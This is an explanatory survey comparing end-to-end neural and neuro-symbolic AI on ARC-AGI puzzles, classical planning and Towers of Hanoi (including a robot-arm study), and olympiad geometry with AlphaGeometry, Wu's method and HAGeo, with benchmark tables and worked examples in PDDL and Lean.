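In the plus-sign puzzle, a program that does nothing is the simplest possible but gets ten cells wrong. A program that lists every changed cell makes no errors but is long, and would grow with each new example. "Recolour every plus sign" is short and makes no errors, so its total of length plus errors is low. "Recolour the largest cluster" does about as well, which shows that compression can't always identify the intended rule.

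AlexNot uses evolutionary search to find such programs, repeatedly varying candidates and keeping good ones. Hand-written pattern-matchers guide the search toward ideas that people find natural, such as objects and movement. The result is a weighted set of possible programs, all of which a person can read.

AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set, the equivalent of 16 puzzles. It used about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which cost $0.000035. Case and Danger compare this with the top three scores on the private set in 2025, the lowest of which was 12.6%, and calculate that AlexNot was over 5,000 times cheaper. The cost advantage is clear, but the accuracy comparison is weaker because developers can study the public puzzles while designing a system and can't study the private ones.

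The pattern-matchers and the choice of program language probably matter a lot. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also ran their evolutionary search without a language model, on the same 120 puzzles and with their own 91 functions. The search found no program that reproduced all the examples of any puzzle.

AlexNot can process all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes, so Case and Danger could add it to NVARC without using much of the twelve hours. The combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Case and Danger conclude that neural and symbolic methods work better together than separately.

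That may be true, but the evidence is thin. Nguyen and Trinh ran the released version of NVARC alone several times, and it averaged 28.96% on the semi-private set, with a standard deviation of 1.94 points. The combination scored about 2.6 points higher, or three puzzles, and roughly one NVARC run in ten would match that score by chance. They also raised NVARC's average to 31.72%, slightly above the combined score, just by training it further on 1,920 real puzzles.

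### Language models that test their programs

In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs per puzzle and scored 43.0% on ARC-AGI-1. Six months later Jeremy Berman reached 53.6% by having a language model improve its best programs over several generations. Writing programs did not transfer easily to ARC-AGI-2. Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes three months of work on models that write programs. The work ended with a score of 1.67% on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set.

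Better language models have since changed this. The table groups ARC-AGI-2 results by test set, because scores from different sets are not directly comparable.

| Test set | System | How it answers | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Tiny Recursive Model | Predicts the grid | 7.8% | – |
| Public | AlexNot | Searches for programs | 13.33% | $0.000035 |
| Public | Claude Opus 4.6 with Symbolica's agent | Reasons and runs code | 85.28% | – |
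| Semi-private | NVARC, average | Predicts the grid | 28.96% | – |
| Semi-private | NVARC with AlexNot | Both | 31.53% | – |
| Semi-private | Qwen3.8-27B, no time limit | Reasoning model | 42.4% | $0.45 |
| Semi-private | Frieder's agents | Write and test programs | 87.22% | – |
| Private | NVARC, 2025 winner | Predicts the grid | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Private | Yi-Chia Chen's system, 2026 winner | – | 91.25% | – |

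Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) compares the same models with and without the ability to run code as they reason. Running code raised GPT-5.2's score by 10 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 20. In contrast, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues found that programs lowered the score, but their model had to give its answer as a program, whereas an agent can use code to test an idea and change course. Symbolica's figures come from the agent's developer, and an agent may also use far more computation.

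*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a leading contest entry. In that entry, several copies of an open language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, each write and test programs, and another step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Nguyen and Trinh used the same model, also with a tool for checking programs, and scored 56.67%. Since both systems check programs, that can't explain the 30-point difference between them. Frieder credits a combination of many choices in design, training and making the model run faster.

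*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set in 2026. They had the same hardware and time limits under which NVARC had won with 24%, so accuracy rose sharply with little change in the computation used per puzzle. A network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the semi-private leaderboard, higher than NVARC and AlexNot together.

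### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, the score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people playing for the first time. A system gets 100% only if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The best verified score from a leading model was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July.

Scores then rose very quickly, but they depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model select notes to carry forward. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

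| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the rest from Faisal. GPT-6 Astra's complete run cost about $26,000 with the standard harness and $19,000 with the adapter. More reasoning often made a run cheaper. With the standard harness, medium effort cost $48,000 and scored only 38.6%, because the model needed more moves.

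ARC Prize doesn't mention running code in its description of either harness. Although GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact symbolic shorthand, apparently no separate program carried out those rules, so this was end-to-end neural reasoning by the definition used here.

Other systems do run code. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced Schema, a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against its earlier moves and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.33% in ARC Prize's own test.

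The program accounts for only part of that increase. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it with more reasoning effort and kept the better result. Memory also matters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a threefold gain for the same model to retaining its reasoning and condensing its history. With those two features and apparently no executable program, GPT-6 Astra was scoring close to 100% on hidden games by September.

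Programs may still help cheaper models get high scores. Frieder's agents for ARC-AGI-3 use the same open model as before and save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. They scored 75.56% on the contest leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics processor.

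## Planning: Towers of Hanoi, planners and language models

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. In 2023, language models often failed at planning problems with five or fewer blocks, which classical planners (symbolic programs that search for such sequences) solve easily. In a more recent test of 360 much harder problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 without a planner, and the best of three classical planners solved 234. In a simulated robot experiment from 2026, a neuro-symbolic system completed a three-block Towers of Hanoi in 95% of attempts, and an end-to-end neural system did so in 34%. Most of that gap, though, seems to come from how accurately the two systems moved the blocks rather than how well they planned.

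### States, actions and goals

In the Towers of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

A planner needs an exact description of such a problem. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, such as which disk lies on which. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before it can happen, and effects, the facts that it makes true or false. The goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end. Researchers usually write all this in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file lists the kinds of facts and the actions, and a task file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. The Towers of Hanoi needs only one action:

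```
(:action move
  :parameters   (?disk ?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (on ?disk ?from) (clear ?disk) (clear ?to)
                     (smaller ?disk ?to))
  :effect       (and (on ?disk ?to) (clear ?from)
                     (not (on ?disk ?from)) (not (clear ?to))))
```

"Clear" means nothing lies on top. A disk can move onto another disk or an empty peg, so the task file describes every disk as smaller than every peg. With three disks, the shortest plan has seven moves. In the table, disk 1 is the smallest, and each stack is listed from bottom to top.

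| Move | Peg A | Peg B | Peg C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2, 1 | – | – |
| 1. Disk 1 from A to C | 3, 2 | – | 1 |
| 2. Disk 2 from A to B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3. Disk 1 from C to B | 3 | 2, 1 | – |
| 4. Disk 3 from A to C | – | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5. Disk 1 from B to A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6. Disk 2 from B to C | 1 | – | 3, 2 |
| 7. Disk 1 from A to C | – | – | 3, 2, 1 |

A classical planner finds the actions whose preconditions hold in the starting state, computes the states they lead to, and continues from there until it reaches the goal. Three disks have only 27 legal arrangements, so a planner could try them all. But each extra disk triples that number, and practical problems can have far more states. Planners therefore use a heuristic, an estimate of how far each state is from the goal, to decide which states to explore first. One common heuristic is the length of a solution to a much easier version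 of the problem, in which actions never make a fact false. LAMA, a planner that often appears in comparisons with language models, also looks for landmarks, which are facts that every solution must make true at some point. One landmark in the puzzle above is that disk 3 is clear, because it can't move until then.

LAMA accepts any valid plan, even if a shorter one exists. It can take only actions that the domain file allows, so its plans are valid whenever the description is right. A language model can write an impossible move, so researchers run its plans through a program such as VAL, which checks every step.

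### The view that language models can't plan

Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced the PlanBench benchmark in 2023. Much of the debate about it concerned Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, as Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) point out in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. Models of the time still could not solve them reliably and failed almost completely when random strings replaced meaningful words such as "stack".

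In 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. As Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) describe the argument in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, a language model has no internal model of how actions change the world, so it can't produce correct plans by itself, but it can help a planner, for example by supplying heuristics. This was a fair reading of the evidence at the time, when even models trained for reasoning cost far more to run than planners and solved fewer problems.

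### Newer models against three planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks. Each language model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. The planners had 30 minutes per problem on a single processor core.

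The table shows how many problems each system solved. For the language models, the second number is how many they solved after every name in the files was replaced with a random string. Changing the names does not affect the planners.

| Domain | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 28 | 29 | 21 → 12 | 34 → 31 |
| Childsnack: serve sandwiches to children with allergies | 18 | 23 | 38 → 33 | 44 → 40 |
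| Floortile: paint a pattern on a floor | 10 | 21 | 10 → 3 | 25 → 18 |
| Miconic: run an elevator | 45 | 45 | 35 → 28 | 36 → 35 |
| Rovers: collect samples on a planet | 34 | 31 | 14 → 10 | 16 → 15 |
| Sokoban: push boxes to their places | 21 | 22 | 15 → 7 | 15 → 14 |
| Spanner: collect tools and tighten nuts | 15 | 30 | 45 → 38 | 45 → 44 |
| Transport: deliver packages | 33 | 33 | 27 → 21 | 30 → 34 |
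| Total | 204 | 234 | 205 → 152 | 245 → 231 |

The third planner, DecStar, solved 227 problems. Of the older models, GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20, so nearly all of GPT-5's ability was new. Corrêa and colleagues think its training for reasoning is the likely cause.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall lead depends on the choice of domains. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 211 to 201. Using the best of the three planners in each domain would solve 253 problems, more than Gemini did. The language models were strongest where a plan repeats the same few actions, as in serving sandwiches, and much weaker than the planners at coordinating rovers. The two approaches seem about equal on this benchmark overall, with very different strengths.

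The results on the renamed problems show that the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not depend much on familiar words, though it may still have relied on having seen the problems before. In its chains of thought, it often recognized four of the domains from their structure alone, such as Sokoban, even though every word was a random string. But it never recognized Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner, and it lost only seven problems in total on those four. Memory of known domains therefore can't explain most of its success.

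The planners still need far less computation and memory. They typically took seconds on one core with 8 gigabytes of memory, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the planners also do much better when a task requires the shortest possible plan.

### Shortest plans in Blocksworld

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, tested that last point on a special kind of Blocksworld problem. Certain "goal blocks" lie buried in different towers, and the task is to stack them in a given order. Because each tower can be cleared separately, a formula gives the length of the shortest plan:

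```
shortest plan = Σ 2 · depth(b) + 2 · (g − 1)
```

Here *g* is the number of goal blocks, and depth(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of goal block *b*. Moving a block out of the way takes two actions, one to lift it and one to put it on the table. Each goal block except the lowest then takes two more actions. If there are two goal blocks, one with seven blocks on top of it and the other with three, the shortest plan has 2 · 10 + 2 = 22 actions.

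The team made four series of increasingly large problems. In the last series, each tower held two goal blocks, so clearing the towers one by one was no longer the best method.

| What grows | Problems | Solved by LAMA | Solved by Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini's shortest plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towers, heights and goal blocks together | 33 | 7 | 16 | 16 |
| Number of towers and goal blocks | 43 | 5 | 14 | 9 |
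| Height of the towers | 48 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| Number of towers, two goal blocks in each | 50 | 10 | 18 | 5 |

A planner that guarantees shortest plans solved almost none of the problems. Gemini failed on more than half of the problems in every series. Bohnet and colleagues write that Gemini tracked the optimum "with near-perfect precision", which is true of many of the plans that worked.

The comparison with LAMA is also less impressive than it looks, because the planners had only 60 seconds per problem. With 30 minutes, LAMA found a Blocksworld plan of 1,194 steps in the experiment by Corrêa and colleagues. A short program written for these towers could produce the shortest plan directly from the description, at least in the first three series. Gemini apparently found that simple method, while LAMA searched as it would on any problem. When two goal blocks shared a tower, Gemini's valid plans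 were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. LAMA, but not Gemini, found the shortest plan on the problems with eight and ten towers.

The experiment gives better evidence about how the model plans. In successful attempts, Gemini wrote about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, regardless of its length. Summaries of its reasoning show it listing the blocks above each goal block and then removing them in order. Both suggest it worked through the problem step by step, using its own text as memory. When the team disguised the towers as an abstract graph, Gemini solved about as many problems in the first three series as it did with the undisguised towers.

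### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known evidence against language models' ability to plan is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), from Apple. The team tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Towers of Hanoi, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves to solve with *n* disks.

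Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy fell to about zero on larger puzzles. Near that point they also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit. Supplying the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Sceptics saw these results as confirming their view. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, an essay in Communications of the ACM, argued that even the newest reasoning models could not reason reliably beyond their training data.

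Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the Apple team had mistaken practical limits for failures of reasoning. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, and nobody may be left with another person's partner unless their own is there too. A boat that holds three cannot get six or more pairs across under this rule, yet the team counted every such attempt as a failure. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short on purpose. One had written that the pattern continues and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

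The objection about River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with six or more pairs. They pointed out that their models had already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), which tested it only on solvable versions. The model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That version is easier than it sounds, because one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others across. Gemini had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

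The objection about output length explains much less. At Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, well above the point of collapse. Deliberate shortening can't be the main cause either, because it wouldn't make a model break the rules. In Apple's eight-disk puzzles, which need 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, it still began to fail at around eight disks.

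Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they nearly always wrote a correct one, which shows that they could state the method. The Apple team replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and that it had wanted to test whether models can carry out the steps themselves. The section on tools covers models that can run such programs.

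### Small errors over many moves

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even a small, constant error rate per move would look like a sudden collapse in accuracy. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, and a single error ruins the solution. It would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and under 1% with nine.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. It asked models to write the first moves for a ten-disk puzzle, with the disk labels shuffled so that they could not recite a memorized solution. As the number of moves grew, accuracy fell in the way expected if small random errors accumulate. Shojaee and colleagues had objected that DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight disks even when it always chose its most probable next word. That rules out random word choice as the main cause, but a model can still make occasional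 errors in its calculations when its word choice is not random.

If small errors are the problem, correcting them at every step should remove the collapse. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, calls a language model separately for each move. Each call contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. MAKER discards answers that are too long or badly formatted, and keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and wrong answers all agree with one another (the worst case), the chance of completing *s* moves without error is

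```
P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)
```

With *p* = 99.9% and no voting, a model would have almost no chance of completing a million moves. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance to about 99.9%. MAKER used this lead with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without special training for reasoning, and solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The surrounding program only passed on positions, checked formats and counted votes, so the language model applied the rules of the puzzle throughout.

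Working one move at a time isn't enough without these precautions. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) connected two models to a program that tracked the disks and blocked illegal moves. The models failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once, often because they got stuck in loops. They received the full history of their moves at every step, which may have encouraged them to repeat it, and there was no vote to correct a bad choice. The experiment used older models and only one run for each setting, so it is weak evidence about the exact puzzle size at which models fail.

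*The Illusion of Thinking* still shows that reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long, exact procedure in one go, even when they had the instructions. It is poor evidence that they could not plan, because a simple rule determines every move in the Towers of Hanoi, so a puzzle with many disks mainly tests accuracy over many steps. Models can surely handle longer puzzles now, since GPT-5 wrote a valid elevator plan of 1,729 steps for Corrêa and colleagues. Still, a short conventional program solves any of these puzzles without error, which is a good reason to leave long mechanical procedures to a symbolic component.

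### A robot that plays Towers of Hanoi

All these experiments give the problem to the model as text. A robot also has to see the objects and move them. In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of doing this with a simulated robot arm, using coloured blocks as the disks and three areas on a table as the pegs.

The end-to-end system was π0, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and directly outputs the robot's movements. The company Physical Intelligence had already trained π0 on many robot tasks, and the researchers trained it further on 300 demonstrations. Half were complete games with three blocks, chosen from a set of four. The others began from random legal positions. During the test, π0's only instruction was "Play Towers of Hanoi".

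The neuro-symbolic system learned from 50 demonstrations of picking up a block and placing it somewhere. It never saw a complete game. It works in four steps:

1. People label the transitions between the situations in the demonstrations. A logic solver uses the resulting graph to work out a PDDL domain, including the preconditions and effects of each action.
2. For each action, neural networks learn to imitate the demonstrated movements. These networks start from random numbers and gradually refine them into a movement.
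3. A classical planner, Metric-FF, finds a sequence of actions from the starting position to the goal.
4. A neural detector locates the blocks in the camera images, and the networks carry out the actions one by one.

To separate planning from movement, the researchers trained a second version of π0 to follow instructions such as "Pick the blue block". In the test, it received the steps of a perfect plan one at a time. Each result below comes from 50 attempts.

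| | π0 alone | π0 with perfect plans | Neuro-symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a single block | 87.0% | 59.6% | 99.0% |
| Three-block game | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Four-block game | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Training time | 40 hours | 40 hours | 34 minutes |
| Training energy | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ | 0.85 MJ |
| Energy per three-block attempt | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ | 0.83 kJ |

### How much of the gap comes from planning

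The version of π0 that received perfect plans didn't complete a single game, which suggests that planning wasn't the model's main weakness. Duggan and colleagues report that π0 failed mostly because of its movements. It often missed a block, tried again and missed again.

The results for single moves suggest the same cause. A three-block game takes seven moves and a four-block game takes 15. If every move had the same chance of success as in the single-block test, and no system chose a wrong move, the success rates would be as follows.

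| System | Three blocks: expected | Three blocks: actual | Four blocks: expected | Four blocks: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 38% | 34% | 12% | 0% |
| π0 with perfect plans | 3% | 0% | Under 0.1% | 0% |
| Neuro-symbolic | 93% | 95% | 86% | 78% |

This calculation is rough because the moves weren't equally hard. Many of π0's attempts ended early, and those that got past the second move usually succeeded. But differences in handling blocks could explain almost the whole gap in the three-block game, so the 34% and 95% success rates don't clearly show a difference in reasoning.

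The four-block game does show a failure to generalize. The first move should put the smallest block in the middle area, but π0 moved it to the right, as in the three-block games it had trained on. A network that had learned the rules would have chosen the middle. However, the version with perfect plans made the same mistake even when explicitly told to use the middle area, so at least part of the problem was that π0 didn't follow instructions. The planner didn't have this problem, because a fourth block only adds an object to the task file.

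The hybrid also had help that π0 lacked. People had labelled the possible transitions between positions, in effect giving the system the moves the rules allow. Its networks received the positions of the relevant blocks relative to the robot's hand, while π0 worked from whole images. However, π0 had six times as many demonstrations, as well as its earlier training. The researchers also left on a default setting in π0's training software that was meant for a different kind of movement data, but turning it off did not change the overall pattern of results.

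A neural planner might have done nearly as well as the symbolic one. Duggan and colleagues showed GPT-5 pictures of the starting position and the goal, explained the rules and asked for a plan. It gave an optimal plan in 84% of 50 cases and an invalid one in the rest, while two small open models never gave a valid plan. The researchers concluded that such models are unreliable planners, which is reasonable for a robot that must not fail. But if GPT-5's plans had controlled the hybrid's motor skills, the success rate might have been roughly 84% of 95%, or about 80%, which is far closer to the hybrid's result than to π0's. Nobody tested this combination, which would have been the most useful control.

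Training π0 took about 80 times as much energy as training the hybrid, mostly because it took about 70 times as long, and at a somewhat higher power. Marcus's figure of nearly a hundred times, mentioned in the first section, probably comes from this experiment. The researchers used the default number of training steps for π0 and don't report whether fewer would have been enough. They also didn't count the energy used in π0's original training. Including it would widen the gap, although that training also serves the model's other users.

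Some of the saving comes from the symbolic part. Because the planner puts the actions in order, the networks only have to learn to pick up and place a block, which takes only a few short demonstrations. In use, the hybrid ran without a graphics processor. Including failed attempts, π0 used about 27 times as much energy as the hybrid per completed three-block game.

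## Olympiad geometry and mathematical proof

A single wrong step invalidates a proof, so a symbolic component ought to help with mathematics, and it has helped most in geometry. AlphaGeometry2, which pairs a language model with a symbolic engine, solved 42 of 50 formalized problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. But the engine accounts for much of that score, and a program without a neural network did nearly as well on a set of 30 easier problems. On the full contest, general language models reached gold-medal standard in 2025 by writing ordinary prose, and a language model got full marks in 2026. Outside geometry, symbolic programs now matter mostly for checking proofs that language models have helped to write.

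### AlphaGeometry's loop

Google DeepMind introduced the original AlphaGeometry in January 2024. A simple theorem shows how it works: if two sides of a triangle are equal, so are two of its angles. In AlphaGeometry's formal language, the theorem looks like this:

```
triangle p q r; p q = p r ? eqangle q p q r r q r p
```

The part before the question mark describes the figure. The part after it is the goal, which is that the angle between lines QP and QR equals the angle between RQ and RP. Suppose the engine doesn't already have this theorem among its rules. The system then goes through a loop:

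1. The symbolic engine applies its rules to the known facts and adds whatever follows, until nothing new appears. Here it knows only that PQ = PR, which isn't enough to reach the goal.
2. The language model proposes an auxiliary point, meaning one that the problem doesn't mention. A good choice is M, the midpoint of QR.
3. The engine resumes with the new facts. QM equals MR, PQ equals PR, and the triangles PQM and PRM share the side PM. All three sides match, so the triangles are congruent and their angles at Q and R are equal.
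4. If the goal were still out of reach, the language model would propose another point and the engine would try again.

Most of the engine's rules have the form "if these facts hold, then so does this one". The engine also does algebra. It gives every line a direction *d*, the angle that the line makes with the horizontal, and writes a pair of equal angles as an equation:

```
d₂ − d₁ = d₄ − d₃
```

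Adding and subtracting equations between angles yields further equal angles without any geometric rule. For a given figure, the engine can derive everything its rules imply. It can't choose which points to add because there are infinitely many options, so the language model chooses them.

A problem from the 2024 contest asked for a proof that two angles in a complicated figure add up to 180°. AlphaGeometry2 added a single point, E, which formed a right angle with two corners of the triangle. This created several pairs of similar triangles, and the engine used these to complete the proof. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the system solved the problem in 19 seconds once it had it in formal language.

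The engine also produced the language model's training data. A program draws random diagrams, the engine deduces every fact it can about them, and another program traces each fact back to the premises and auxiliary points that its proof needs. The language model's skill at choosing auxiliary points therefore comes largely from the symbolic engine. The original system trained on 100 million synthetic examples and AlphaGeometry2 on about 300 million theorems. None came from human problems, so the system can't have memorized solutions from old contests.

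### AlphaGeometry2's results

In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaGeometry2 on all 45 geometry problems from the contests of 2000 to 2024. The team had to split some of them to write them in formal language, which brought the total to 50. Of these, AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 (84%) and the original AlphaGeometry solved 27 (54%). The team estimates that an average gold medallist would solve 40.9.

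Much of the improvement came from a richer formal language. The original language could express 66% of the problems and the new one 88%, after the team added ways to describe moving points, to relate several angles or distances in one equation, and to ask for the size of an angle. At least nine of the 15 additional problems that AlphaGeometry2 solved could not be stated in the original language. The new language still can't express three-dimensional figures, inequalities, nonlinear equations or figures with an unspecified number of points. AlphaGeometry2 solved all but two of the 44 problems that the new language can express, but only 20 of the 30 very hard problems that experts had nominated for the contest and that were never used.

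The engine also became more than 300 times faster, which cut the time for one set of tests from about 20 minutes to under four seconds. Speed matters because the language model's first suggestion is usually wrong. The system solved 2 of the 26 problems that need an auxiliary point when the model gave only its most probable suggestion, and 9 when it gave 32 varied suggestions. The complete system runs several searches in parallel using several language models, and the searches share any facts they prove about the original figure. A single search solved 38 of the 50 problems.

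The language model had trained on whole proofs, so it could in principle write them without the engine. Chervonyi and colleagues had it attempt 32 proofs of each problem and checked every step. It made almost no grammatical errors and most of its steps were valid, but it never produced a complete proof. Larger models did no better than small ones. Two general-purpose reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and an early Gemini model, also solved none of the 50 problems. The team concluded that language models might eventually manage without symbolic tools, but would need them until they stopped hallucinating.

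In one of its experiments, a model trained on the data in English solved as many problems as one trained on the same data in formal notation. This suggests that the network itself has little need for formal notation, although the engine still requires it as input.

### Geometry without a neural network

Many experimenters have used IMO-AG-30, which contains 30 of the problems that the original formal language could express. The table combines results from several teams.

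| System | Uses a neural network? | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | No | 14 |
| Wu's method | No | 15 |
| Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine | No | 21 |
| Average silver medallist | – | 22.9 |
| HAGeo's engine with random auxiliary points | No | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25 |
| Average gold medallist | – | 25.9 |
| Wu's method and AlphaGeometry | Yes | 27 |
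| HAGeo | No | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Yes | 30 |

Wu's method, which the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in the 1970s, turns geometry into algebra. Each point gets coordinates, and each fact becomes an equation. For example, "AB is perpendicular to CD" becomes

```
(x_B − x_A)(x_D − x_C) + (y_B − y_A)(y_D − y_C) = 0
```

The method then determines whether the equations that describe the figure imply the equation for the goal. The original test of AlphaGeometry listed Wu's method as solving ten of the 30 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, ran it again and solved 15, although their software could not express four of the 30. It solved 14 of the 15 within five seconds on a laptop. AlphaGeometry had failed to solve two of the 15. However, Wu's method produces pages of algebra that people can't follow as a geometric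 argument.

In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) go further and replace the language model. Their system, HAGeo, computes the coordinates of everything in a diagram and looks for coincidences, such as three lines that meet at one point or a midpoint that lies on a circle. Such points are often useful in a proof. HAGeo picks some of them at random and runs the engine, repeating this up to 4,096 times. It solved 28 of the 30 problems on ordinary processors.

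Even completely random points were enough to solve 25 problems, as many as AlphaGeometry solved. This shows that a good engine can solve most of these problems with very little guidance. It doesn't show that AlphaGeometry's language model was useless, because the engines were different. HAGeo's is about 20 times faster and can prove that two points with different definitions are the same point, which the original AlphaGeometry couldn't do.

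Guidance matters more on harder problems. Duan and colleagues collected 409 olympiad problems that users of a mathematics platform had rated for difficulty from 1 to 7. Their average rating was 3.47, compared with 2.85 for IMO-AG-30. Random points and HAGeo each had 2,048 attempts per problem.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 161 | 73.3% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
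| 3–4 | 112 | 39.3% | 55.4% | 77.7% |
| 4–5 | 71 | 18.3% | 18.3% | 40.8% |
| 5–6 | 43 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 11.6% |
| 6–7 | 22 | 0% | 0% | 4.5% |
| All | 409 | 43.3% | 49.9% | 64.3% |

HAGeo and the random method use the same engine, so the gap between them comes only from how they choose points. The gap is widest in the middle of the range. This suggests that good choices help a lot but don't have to come from a neural network. The test included only the original version of AlphaGeometry, with a smaller search than its developers had used, so it doesn't show whether AlphaGeometry2's language models would beat HAGeo on hard problems.

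A general-purpose language model is a poor substitute for one trained on geometry. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to propose points to a symbolic engine. The gains were only modest, and typically came on easier problems that needed at most one extra point. Both models are now old, and stronger ones might choose better points.

Duan and colleagues also found a mistake in AlphaGeometry's published proof of a 2020 problem. One step relies on three points lying on a line, which the proof never establishes. Although a symbolic engine applies fixed rules, programming mistakes can still lead to invalid proofs. Duan and colleagues therefore count AlphaGeometry's score as 24, and they had an IMO gold medallist check HAGeo's proofs by hand.

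### Lean, AlphaProof and the 2024 olympiad

Lean is a formal language that can express theorems from any field of mathematics, and it comes with a proof checker. This short Lean proof shows that the sum of two even whole numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_even (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

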